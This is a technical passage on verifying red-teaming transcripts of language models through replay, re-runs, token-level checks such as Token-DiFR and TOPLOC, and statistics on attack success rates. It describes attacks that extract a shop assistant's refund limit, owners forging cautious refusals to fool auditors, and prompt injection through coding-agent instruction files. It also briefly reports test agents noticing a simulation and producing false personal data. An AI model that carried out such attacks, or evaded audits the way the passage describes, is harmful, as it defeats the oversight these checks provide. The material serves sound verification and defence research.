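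The tester can ask the owner to switch on batch invariance for the test. The tester can then partly check from outside whether the owner has done so, by sending the same long-answer prompt many times at temperature zero, during both busy and quiet hours. Any difference between the answers shows that something in the setup still varies. Identical answers are weaker evidence, because they might come from a cache.

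If the tester runs the attacker and the judge on its own machines, however, it can use batch-invariant kernels and record the conditions without anyone's permission. Once the tester opens its commitment, a checker with the same type of GPU can feed the recorded target replies to the committed attacker and see whether it writes the same 2,000 messages, token for token. If an engineer had rewritten even one message by hand, rounding error could not explain the mismatch.

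## Replaying the conversation: stored answers, resent messages and fresh runs

A checker can use record and replay by feeding the target's recorded replies to the committed attacker and comparing the messages it writes with the recorded ones. Programmers developed this technique for faults they couldn't reproduce. It works well for the attacker's half of a run, but the target's half is harder because the second party usually has no copy of the target.

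### From debugging to checking someone else's computer

When a program behaves differently between runs, it has usually received something different from outside, such as a network message that arrived late. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger developed at Mozilla that logs every unpredictable input a program receives. On replay, the program's own code runs again, but when it tries to read a file, rr supplies the logged contents instead of opening the file. The rest of the run repeats because a processor nearly always does the same thing with the same inputs.

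rr's conditions don't hold in a dispute over a red-teaming run. The hardware must give the same results when a computation is repeated, which a busy GPU server doesn't do without special care, and the recording must be made without anyone trying to subvert it.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to parties who don't trust each other. In this system, Alice can check software running on Bob's computer. Bob's machine keeps a hash-chained log of its messages and any unpredictable events, and both sides sign what they send. Alice starts a reference copy of the software in the same initial state, feeds it the logged inputs, and checks that it sends the same messages as Bob's machine. The method could catch all 26 cheats the researchers had downloaded for the online game Counterstrike. Replay alone wouldn't be enough, because Bob's machine could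 log false inputs that make a dishonest run look correct. The signatures stop it from forging Alice's messages.

In the running example, the tester's attacker takes the place of Bob's software, and the signed target replies are its inputs. The log must also show that nothing else reached the attacker. If an engineer typed hints during the run and the software logged them as ordinary input, the replay would still match and would not reveal the engineer's help.

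The checker can replay only some of the 200 goals. Haeberlen and colleagues take snapshots so that an auditor can check selected parts of a long run, though an error in an unchecked part can affect everything after it. That risk is small if the attacker starts each goal afresh, but an attacker that carries notes from one goal to the next needs a fuller check.

Without a reference copy of the target, the parties have to decide what runs live and what comes from the record. People use the word "replay" for several of these arrangements. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for keeping sealed records of AI agents, lists four modes of replay and promises repeatable results only for the one that substitutes stored model responses. For a red-teaming run, three arrangements matter most:

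| Arrangement | Attacker | Target | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playback | Live or recorded | Stored answers | The test software, the scoring and, if live, the attacker |
| Resending | Recorded messages | Live | The target's answers to those messages |
| Re-run | Live | Live | Whether the attack works again |

### Playback

The program agrepl records an agent's network traffic through a proxy, which sits between the agent and the internet. During playback, agrepl cuts off the network and answers every request from the record. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) reports perfect fidelity in 250 playbacks across five workloads and a 98.3% reduction in median time per step.

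So 250 perfect playbacks are good evidence that the recording software works, but they aren't evidence about the model. If the shop's assistant once confirmed that a $600 claim goes to a supervisor, playback will return that confirmation every time, even if the assistant would now refuse. Playback also can't reveal a forged transcript, because it returns forged answers just as reliably as real ones.

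Playback is still worth doing because it can settle disputes about scoring without querying the target model again. A second party can rerun the judge on the 2,000 stored replies, try a stricter pass mark, or check whether the parser missed an answer. If the judge is a language model, its verdicts may also vary between runs, so the second party should score borderline conversations several times.

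Playback tests a component only if that component runs live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) demonstrated this with six small agents that had each done something unsafe, such as issuing a refund whose amount came from the order number. They added a safeguard to the faulty tool in each agent and then made 192 small alterations to the safeguarded code. Their tests caught none of the alterations when the recording supplied every answer, including the tool's, but caught 51 when the tool ran live on the recorded input. Another 31 changed the tool's behaviour on that input, but only in details the tests did not check.

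Software that plays back answers also has to decide which stored answer to return for each request. Chronicle matches them by position, so the third call to a model gets the third recorded answer. It stops if the number of calls changes, but it doesn't detect a change of order. Matching by position alone is risky with a live attacker. Suppose the recorded attacker sent a question about a $600 claim and the checker's copy sends one about a $500 claim. The software would return the stored "yes" to a question the target never received. It should instead stop at the first message that differs from the record and report it, since that difference is what the checker is looking for.

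### Resending

Resending the recorded messages produces new evidence about the target, but they may no longer fit the conversation. Suppose the attacker asked in its second message what counts as a large claim, and the target replied, "Usually more than a few hundred dollars." In its third message, the attacker wrote, "You said a few hundred dollars, so $400 wouldn't need a supervisor?" When the second party resends the messages, the target answers the second one with "I can open a claim for you. What is your order number?" The third message now refers to a remark the target didn't make in this run.

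If the target refuses from then on, its owner can't claim to have fixed the weakness, because an adaptive attacker would have changed its approach. The misquotation could also accidentally help the attack, for instance if the target corrects it by giving the real figure.

Resending is sound for the first message of each goal, for single-message attacks, and for attackers that don't read the replies. Otherwise, its value depends on how long the new conversation stays close to the old one.

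Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured this for coding agents. She recorded agents working on software faults at temperature zero, then restored each run 30% or 70% of the way through and let either the same model or a different one continue live. After the 30% point, a 14-billion-parameter model repeated, on average, 74% of its own remaining recorded commands before first departing from them. A four-billion-parameter model, compressed in a different format, repeated 27%. When the other model took over, the figures were 8% or less.

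Gonuguntla counted any difference in a command as a departure, and some of those differences were probably harmless. But the drop after a change of model is large enough to matter to an owner who updates the target and resends old attacks to show that it is safer. Most of the old messages would appear in conversations they weren't written for.

### Restoring the history and sampling again

The second party can avoid this problem by giving the target the recorded conversation up to a chosen turn, including the target's own answers, and asking only for the next answer. It repeats this request many times. Every attempt starts from the same history, so the attacker's last message always makes sense.

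If the target fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that *n* independent attempts all miss the failure is:

*P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a failure occurs 30% of the time, 20 samples miss it with probability 0.0008. So if the tester says that an answer is typical and none of 20 samples resembles it, something is wrong with the record, the restored history or the target. If a failure occurs 1% of the time, 20 samples miss it with probability 0.82, so an owner who doesn't find it in 20 samples hasn't shown that the recorded answer was fabricated. Reducing that probability to 0.05 takes about 300 samples.

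Each sample needs a different seed, and the server must not return cached copies. If the tester reported 60 successes, sampling the decisive answer in each 20 times would take 1,200 replies, or 360,000 tokens, which is fewer than the original run used.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a test of this kind on AI agents that played doctors in simulated consultations. The researchers restored each consultation to the point just before the final diagnosis and sampled the diagnosis ten times. Depending on the model, only 40% to 61% of consultations led to the same result, right or wrong, all ten times. In 17% to 34%, the same history produced both correct and incorrect diagnoses often enough for the researchers to call it ambiguous. They had chosen cases that the models got right only some of the time, so these figures probably overstate the problem for easier cases. Even so, a single recorded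 answer often doesn't show what the model would usually do next.

A restored history must come from a signed transcript, because a tester could otherwise insert a fake answer in which the target had already revealed half the secret. That might well make the next disclosure more likely. The history may also lack the target's hidden reasoning, which only the target's owner can restore.

Sampling the last answer doesn't show how likely the attacker was to get that far. To estimate that, the second party has to let the attacker continue live from several points in the conversation. Suppose 90% of continuations from turn nine end in disclosure, 60% from turn five, and 20% from the start. The attack then works one time in five, and the recorded success was a fairly lucky run. The owner will quote the 20% and the tester the 90%, so they should agree beforehand which rate is relevant to their question.

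### Tools, clocks and databases

Restoring the conversation is enough for a target that only produces text. If the shop's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, the second party also has to restore the order database. Otherwise, the database may show that the assistant has already paid the refund the attacker is asking for.

*Proof of Execution* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, sorts what an agent depends on by how well a replay can reproduce it. Code that always gives the same result can be run again. A database needs a snapshot, a saved copy of its contents at a given moment. Other dependencies, such as a courier's live tracking site, may be impossible to reproduce if nobody saved what they returned.

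A list of recorded results can't replace every tool when the target is live. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that the agent may make a request that has no recorded result. The parties then need a rule for unmatched requests, or a simulated service that can answer them.

Nine participants in an international network, including the UK, Singapore, Japan and the European Commission, had to build such services for a joint test of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the part of the test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks and 132 tools in each language. Some of the public test collections the organisers drew on used a language model to simulate each tool. The model could respond to any request, but the same request could get different results. The organisers wrote those tools by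 hand instead, so that they could compare agents consistently across languages.

Hand-written tools also caused problems. A simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub didn't support common search terms that agents kept using. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and one produced false personal data while advising responsible use of "such simulations". The organisers also found that agents sometimes complied with a task and sometimes refused a similar one. They suspected chance but couldn't confirm it, because the main results came from one run per language and model.

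The UK led a separate part of the test on hacking tasks, in which agents attempted each task ten times. According to UK AISI's project summary, *International joint testing exercise*, agents encountered bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Repeating the tasks more times would not have fixed this, because restoring a snapshot also restores its bugs. The parties should therefore read some of the failed conversations before agreeing that an environment is fit for the test.

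### When an identical copy behaves differently

Restoring an environment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot with the original seed and continued with a fixed program, so no language model could add variation. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases with a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20% rate.

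The snapshots had matching hashes and the seed was right, but the snapshots didn't record how many random numbers the original run had already used. Each copy restarted the random sequence, so its tools failed at different moments from the original's. Saving the position in the sequence made all 24 cases match.

The copies agreed with each other every time, even when they all differed from the original. A second party that restores a snapshot five times and gets five identical results therefore still has to compare one of them with the original run to check that the restoration is correct. Comparing only the final scores would not have revealed the difference here, since the score was the same in every case.

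In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a similar problem in older records. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of a GPT-4o agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the stated settings, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68.

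Most of the 29 mismatches under the stated settings were minor. In 25 of them, the first difference was in a login token, a string that proves a user has signed in, because the software had drawn a different expiry time. Of these, 24 still ended with the same database contents and verdict, and the other never finished. The remaining four had real differences in the database, although the verdict matched. Ignoring login tokens in the comparison could hide a difference that matters, because a live agent reads them and might react.

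Freezing the clock, as Liu and Lu did, didn't prevent this, and even copies that matched fully could behave differently afterwards. One run passed every check both with and without the resets. Liu and Lu then had the program log out and try to use an earlier login token. The token still worked in one copy, but the server rejected it in the other. The resets had produced the same token at every login, so logging out cancelled the earlier one too. The checks hadn't covered the list of cancelled tokens, which wasn't in the database. In a red-teaming run, a difference like this could determine whether the target issues a forbidden refund or gets an error message.

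Restoration can still be reliable in simpler settings. Gonuguntla rebuilt each coding environment by starting a fresh copy and rerunning the recorded commands. In 707 of 708 cases, every command returned the same success or error code as before. Those environments ran on one machine without outside services, so a shop with a payment provider would be harder to restore.

### Re-run

A re-run starts the attacker and target from the committed starting point and lets them have a new conversation. It is the only method that tests the whole attack, but also the least likely to reproduce the original text.

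If each token matches the original independently with probability 0.999, a 300-token reply matches in full only 74% of the time, and all ten replies for one goal match 5% of the time. About ten of the 200 conversations would then be identical. Independence is a simplification, since near-ties between candidate tokens cluster at particular places, and the calculation stops applying once a changed reply leads the attacker to send a different message.

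Even a per-token match rate of 0.999 may be too high. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For one model, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. A median of 56 corresponds to a match rate of about 0.988 per token if the tokens are independent. At that rate, only about 2% of 300-token replies would match in full.

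In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Different conversations can also reach the same result. If the attacker in the shop example tries $550 instead of $600 on turn four, it will still end up close to the refund limit by turn ten. A re-run can therefore confirm a success without repeating any of the original replies.

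The parties have to decide in advance what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. The model reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. A judge comparing decisions would rate these three runs as identical, but a judge checking whether the agent alerted a human would not.

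A re-run that matches the original exactly can also be suspicious. The parties should expect 2,000 identical replies if the server uses batch-invariant kernels and the original seeds, but on an ordinary server they suggest that the owner returned stored answers instead of running the model again. Drawing a new joint seed for the attacker makes this much harder, because the attacker will soon write messages for which the owner has no stored reply.

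## Checking recorded answers against the stated model without regenerating them

A re-run tests the target as it is now, so it can't show which model generated the 2,000 replies in the original transcript. The owner's signature can't show this either. A second party with a trusted copy of the target can check the recorded replies directly, without generating new ones.

### Reading the record one token at a time

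The checker uses teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each token from the recorded text before it. The checker gives the trusted copy the whole conversation, and the copy scores the possible next tokens at each position in the target's replies. The checker then adds the noise that the shared seed produces for that position, as a Gumbel-max sampler would, and checks whether the recorded token has the highest total.

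Teacher forcing stops small differences from growing. Suppose the 40th token of a 300-token reply is "above", but rounding makes the checker's copy of the model rank "over" higher. In a re-run, the replies would diverge there, and the other 260 tokens would no longer be comparable. With teacher forcing, the checker notes one mismatch and moves on to the 41st token, with "above" still in the text.

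Teacher forcing is also fast, because a model can read the tokens of an existing text all at once but has to write new ones one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second, and Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, at up to 100 times. One pass over a finished conversation covers all ten replies, so the running example takes 200 passes.

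### Token-DiFR: how far off is a mismatch?

Some mismatches are near-ties and others are hard to explain, so simply counting them wastes information. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token fell short:

*δ = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓᵣ + T · gᵣ)*

Here *r* is the recorded token and *v* is the token the checker's copy would have chosen. As before, *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* is its noise and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. In the earlier example from the shop's assistant, the totals were 1.76 for "above", 1.72 for "over" and 0.37 for "like". A recorded "over" would give a *δ* of 0.04, which rounding could easily explain. A recorded "like" would give 1.39, which is much harder to explain.

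The checker's top-k or top-p filter sometimes removes the recorded token, which makes *δ* infinite. The checker therefore caps every *δ* before averaging over many tokens.

The checker also has to know how large the average gets when nobody cheats. To find out, Karvonen and colleagues generated text with the correct model on several hardware set-ups and scored it the same way. A checker can then set the limit so that, say, only 1% of honest batches exceed it. The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 chat prompts and then deliberately introduced faults.

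The table shows AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first fault is 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights with far fewer digits to save money. The second is storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits.

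| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Wrong seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 | 0.9999 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |

A single 300-token reply is usually enough to detect 4-bit weights. But if the limit wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, a check of all 2,000 replies will flag about 20 even if every reply is honest. The parties should treat a flagged reply as a reason to look closer, and base any accusation on many replies or on a very large score.

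### Where Token-DiFR weakens

The clearest failure is in the temperature column, where Token-DiFR could not reliably detect the small change when the honest baseline mixed results from A100 and H200 GPUs, because differences between the chips hid it. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the checker used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the server.

The match rate of over 98% did not hold in every setup. It was about 99% for the two smaller models, but honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched at only 97% of positions on an A100 and 95% with the Hugging Face software. Runs with the wrong seed still matched at 76% to 85% of positions, because one token is often so probable that the noise makes no difference. Even a match rate of 85% can therefore mean that the server did not use the agreed seed.

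The untampered Hugging Face runs had an average *δ* of 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main honest baseline because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. That is reasonable in a study, but in a real dispute an honest owner who used that software would appear to have cheated. The parties should therefore agree on the software first and calibrate with it.

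Averages can also hide rare faults. In one test, the sampler ignored the model's scores 1% of the time and picked one of the top two tokens at random. The ordinary average did not detect this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but an average of only the most extreme 0.01% of values detected it with 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. They sketch a version that would handle it, but the server would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an addition. They also did not test constrained decoding, which forces a reply into a fixed format, and their prompts were ordinary chat requests, not attacks.

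### A forged refusal may look wrong only at the start

Attacks raise a problem that ordinary chat doesn't, because a forged refusal can be hard to detect. Suppose the target was about to reveal the refund limit, but the owner's server had a more cautious model answer instead: "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The trusted copy would give the first word a poor score. But once "I'm sorry, but" is in the text, even a model that would have complied will probably predict the rest of the refusal. Teacher forcing scores each word given the recorded words before it, which keeps an honest mismatch from spreading but can also limit the evidence of a forgery to a word or two.

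A single suspicious token is weak evidence that a recorded answer doesn't match the stated model. When Karvonen and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, about one honest token in 10,000 had a *δ* above 1.9, and the checker's filters excluded another four in 10,000. At those rates, an honest run with 600,000 target tokens would contain about 300 such tokens.

The checker can do better by looking at first tokens separately. If they behave like other tokens, only about one honest reply in 2,000 should have a first token this bad. One such refusal would still be ambiguous, but thirty would be strong evidence of a substitution, even if the average over the whole run looked normal.

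### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A checker can get more evidence per token from activations, the internal values that a model computes before the scores. The server has to save a compact fingerprint of the activations while generating the answer, and the checker compares it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. The checker doesn't need the sampling seed.

Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the thousands of activations at one position by a random matrix that both sides share. This leaves a short list of numbers, and lists from similar activations stay close together:

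*f = P · a, d = ‖f − f′‖*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *P* is the matrix, *f* is the server's fingerprint and *f′* is the checker's. A large distance *d* means the two computations differed. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting the 8-bit memory took up to about 20 tokens on the noisiest model.

TOPLOC takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding disturbs them least. TOPLOC stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, rather than each value with its position. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so the fingerprints for the whole running example would fit in five megabytes.

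In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest answer across several GPU set-ups and rejected every answer from a different model. It also rejected every answer written under a hidden instruction, such as one to praise tacos. Detecting hidden instructions would be useful in red-teaming, since the target's owner could secretly tell it to be extra careful during the test. TOPLOC is weaker at detecting quantization, with only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation in the same tests. Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

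Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the target model generated the answer. An owner can have a cautious model write a refusal, feed that refusal to the real target, and save the resulting fingerprint. The checker then feeds the same refusal to the trusted copy and gets a match. Ong and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect this.

This trick has limited appeal for a company trying to save money, because the company still has to run the expensive model. But an owner whose market access depends on the result would gladly pay to process 600,000 tokens twice. Token-DiFR is the better defence because the refusal would also have to match the noise from a seed that the owner didn't choose. Using both methods would combine a sensitive check of the model with a check of the sampling.

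### Tests without a shared seed

Many hosted models don't accept a seed, but they can be tested at temperature zero, where the checker only has to check whether each recorded token had the highest score. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. One service looked close to the full-precision model, and another looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A service could still pass this test by running the real model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

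At other temperatures, the checker can compare distributions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality test, which Karvonen and colleagues summarise, takes one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy. It then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

*MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)*

Here *x* and *x′* are answers from the service, *y* and *y′* are answers from the copy, and *k* measures how alike two answers are, for instance by the share of positions with the same character. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

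Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, so it suits a transcript. The trusted copy generates about 100 answers to the same prompt, and the checker ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its tokens are to the copy. If the stated model generated the answer, every rank should be equally likely. Ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts suggest a different model. For the running example, the copy would have to generate 200,000 replies, or 60 million tokens. The test also failed to reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

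*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by how often they give each possible one-word answer to an everyday question. The question looks harmless, so a dishonest service would find it hard to spot and treat differently. This makes the method a good test of which model a service normally runs, but much weaker evidence of what happened when the attacker asked about refund limits.

All these tests leave a cheating owner more freedom than a shared seed does. Suppose the target would give a harmful answer to some message 30% of the time. The owner's server could draw three answers and return the most cautious, which would reduce the rate to 0.3³, or about 3%. Each returned answer would still be a sample from the stated model, so its wording might not look odd. If the server did this only for messages that resembled attacks, a test with everyday questions would not detect it. A shared seed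 prevents this because it allows only one draw.

A simple check that needs no seed measures how improbable the recorded tokens were on average, but it can be easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues fooled it by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's. The check then detected the quantized model little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit of unofficial model services, some of which appeared to run the right model but didn't behave like it.

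### How many replies to check

If a fraction *p* of the replies are forged and the checker tests *k* at random, the probability of testing at least one forged reply is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If the owner forged 20 of the 2,000 replies (1%), a random check of 200 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one forgery. If the owner forged only one, the chance would be 10%. The chance of catching the owner is lower if the test can miss a forgery. For example, if it detects a forged reply 80% of the time, the 87% falls to 80%.

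Sampling works well against an owner who uses a cheaper model for everything. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula to check samples of a server's computation. At its default settings, a server could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. That tolerance is sensible for catching companies that cut costs, but a red-teaming result can depend on one sentence. To lower the attack success rate from 30% to 25%, the owner might need to forge only ten replies, and a random check of 200 replies would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

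The checker should therefore test every decisive reply. If the parties dispute whether the 60 successes were real, the decisive replies are those in which the target failed. If the tester suspects that the owner softened some answers, any reply in the 140 unsuccessful conversations could be decisive, because one extra refusal might have stopped the attack.

Checking every reply is often simpler. To test the reply on turn ten, the copy has to process the nine turns before it, so testing one random reply from each of the 200 conversations would take about 55% of the work of testing all 2,000 replies. The checker could reduce the work further by testing 20 whole conversations chosen at random. But if the owner had put all 20 forged replies into two conversations, the sample would include at least one of those two only 19% of the time.

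Sampling is more useful when each check takes a lot of computation, for example when the checker reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. The parties should draw the sample only after both have signed the transcript, using randomness that neither controls. Otherwise the owner would know which replies would go unchecked and could forge them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

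Suppose the trusted copy gives a decisive token a *δ* of 3, and the owner blames rounding. The parties could argue about this indefinitely, because a language model performs thousands of operations for each token and small differences can enter at any of them. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, describe a way to find the operation where the two sides part. Applied to this dispute, it would work as follows:

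1. Before the test, the owner commits to the weights and to the list of operations. The parties measure how much honest GPUs differ on each operation.
2. When a dispute arises, the owner splits the list in two and commits to the values that went into and came out of each part.
3. The checker recomputes both parts and picks the first whose output differs by more than the agreed limit. Both sides now agree on what went into that part.
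4. They split that part again and continue until one operation is left.

The models that Yao and colleagues tested had 1,000 to 5,000 operations, so this took 11 to 13 rounds. In total, the checker did 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computation as running the model once.

There are two ways to judge the final operation. The first sets a bound at the largest rounding error that the rules of computer arithmetic allow. A result outside this bound is definitely wrong, but for language models the bound was 100 to 1,000 times wider than the differences between real GPUs. The second has a committee repeat the operation and vote on whether the owner's result is within limits that Yao and colleagues set at three times the largest difference they measured across four GPU types.

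They also tried to cheat by adding small errors throughout the calculation to change the model's next token. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded when the errors had to stay within the worst-case bounds, and none succeeded when the errors had to stay within the measured limits. There were no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

This would suit two states quite well because the owner wouldn't have to show the committee members the whole model, only the inputs and weights for one operation. The checker, however, still needs the whole model. Yao and colleagues ran their tests in FP32, not the less precise BF16 that most servers use, and they only sketched how the method would work for text generated token by token. In their sketch, the parties first search for the earliest bad token. Teacher forcing would make that search unnecessary because it already gives a score for every position.

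### Insisting on exact equality

EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, instead allows no tolerance. Each request fixes the GPU type, the software versions and the seed, and the service adds numbers in a fixed order (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, *EigenAI*, 2026). The server signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer. If somebody challenges the answer within a set period, a committee runs the request again inside secure enclaves and compares the results byte for byte. The server's operator loses deposited money unless at least two-thirds of the committee get the same bytes as the server.

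The company ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, for 10,000 runs in total, and all the results matched. No results matched when it compared an A100 with an H100.

Requiring exact equality removes the freedom that tolerance leaves the owner. If 2% of tokens are near-ties, a 300-token reply contains about six. If the check accepts either choice at each one, up to 64 versions of the reply pass, and the owner could return the most cautious. With exact equality, only one version passes, so a single forged word exposes the owner. Exact equality also makes the start of a refusal much easier to judge.

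When the check requires exact equality, any accidental error looks like fraud. Alves and colleagues traced mismatches during testing to faulty memory and now require error-correcting memory. Exact equality still seems better for a planned test on a dedicated server, provided the parties investigate a mismatch before punishing anyone. Allowing a tolerance is more practical for an old transcript or for a server whose exact conditions nobody recorded.

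### Someone trusted has to hold the weights

Token-DiFR, the fingerprint methods and both ways of settling disputes require a checker that can run the target. The seedless tests need a trusted copy, or at least reference answers from one. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods can't check a provider whose weights are closed, except when the provider checks itself. In the running example, the tester has only an interface, so it can't use any of these methods on the target alone.

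The holder also needs everything the target saw, including the hidden system prompt and any reasoning the owner didn't show the tester, as well as labels for replies that came from a filter. Without these, honest answers could look forged, as happened with the services that used an older prompt template. The holder should compare the hash of its copy of the model with the owner's original commitment, or the owner could supply the cautious model and pass every check.

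The tester's half of the conversation is easier to check. Once the tester opens its commitment, anyone with the attacker's weights and seeds can apply Token-DiFR to the attacker's messages, even on a different type of GPU. A message an engineer wrote by hand would probably score badly throughout.

A third party that stores the model's weights could check any logged reply long after the test, given enough shared seeds. But the model's owner must first accept that third party. If the owner rejects every candidate, the tester has 2,000 signed answers and only the owner's claim about which model produced them.

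## Comparing attack success rates when runs cannot be repeated exactly

One authenticated transcript in which the shop's assistant reveals its refund limit proves that this can happen, even if no later run reproduces it. A result with no leaks is weaker evidence because it covers only one attacker with one budget, and it still has a statistical margin of error.

If *n* independent conversations contain no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is:

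*1 − 0.025^(1/n)*

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. If no attack succeeds in 200 conversations, the upper end of the interval for the attack success rate is 1.8%. At that rate, a company that faces a million hostile conversations a year could have 18,000 failures. Lowering the upper end to 0.1% takes about 3,700 conversations with no successful attack.

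Saban's tests of AI agents show that a low success rate for one kind of attack may not apply to another. Attacks that Saban wrote by hand and planted on web pages failed in all 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which gives an upper limit of 2.6% on their success rate. But when the attacks were in instruction files for coding agents, one method succeeded in all 40 attempts on the same Sonnet model, and another set of attempts on GPT-5.4 succeeded 79 times out of 100. The 2.6% limit was reasonable for that kind of browser attack but far too low for the coding agents. It may be a little low even for the browser, because the calculation treats the 140 attempts as independent and many of them shared a task or an attack template.

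A second party needs only one conversation showing a behavior to refute the claim that it never happens, but most disputes will be about rates. If the tester reports a 30% success rate and the second party's re-run gives 24%, the parties need to know how much the rates from two honestly conducted runs can differ.

### How much identical runs differ

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran the same adaptive attack three times against six models. Each run consisted of 42 attacks, with seven goals per model and up to 15 turns per attack. Under their strict criterion, which required complete and usable harmful detail, 28 attacks (66.7%) succeeded in one run, 29 (69.0%) in another and 33 (78.6%) in another.

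For a rate *p* measured on *n* attacks, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval that works well with small samples:

*(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96*

The interval for the first run is about 52% to 79%. The other two results fall inside it, though the third is close to the edge. If all three runs had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a spread at least this large about 44% of the time, so there is no sign that anything changed between runs.

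Shen and colleagues designed their attack to be reproducible, with fixed rules that move it from one phase to the next depending on how the target has responded. This makes it easier to see what two runs have in common, but the success rate still varied by 12 points between runs. They disclose that their detailed breakdowns by model and goal come from the third run. The three runs averaged 71.4%, so a second party comparing a single run of its own with the third should expect to score about seven points lower.

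In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model poses as a relative or colleague and tries to talk an AI agent into sending money or revealing passwords. The researchers measure success directly from the logs of the simulated apps, so no judge adds errors. They repeated part of the test three times for three models in two conditions. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1.

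Those figures come from very small sets of tasks. The reported averages are consistent with ten tasks in one condition and six in the other, so a different result on one task would change the rate by 10 or 17 percentage points, respectively. The full test has 160 tasks per language and should give steadier rates, as He and colleagues argue, but some of its rankings still depend on very small differences. In Chinese, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks.

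The largest set of repeated runs comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), in which four language models each attacked a deliberately insecure server 100 times. The models succeeded fully in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs. Even with 100 runs, the 95% interval for a success rate near 50% extends about ten percentage points either way. Earlier studies of this kind typically used between one and ten runs per model. In ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 56% has about a 95% chance of succeeding three to eight times.

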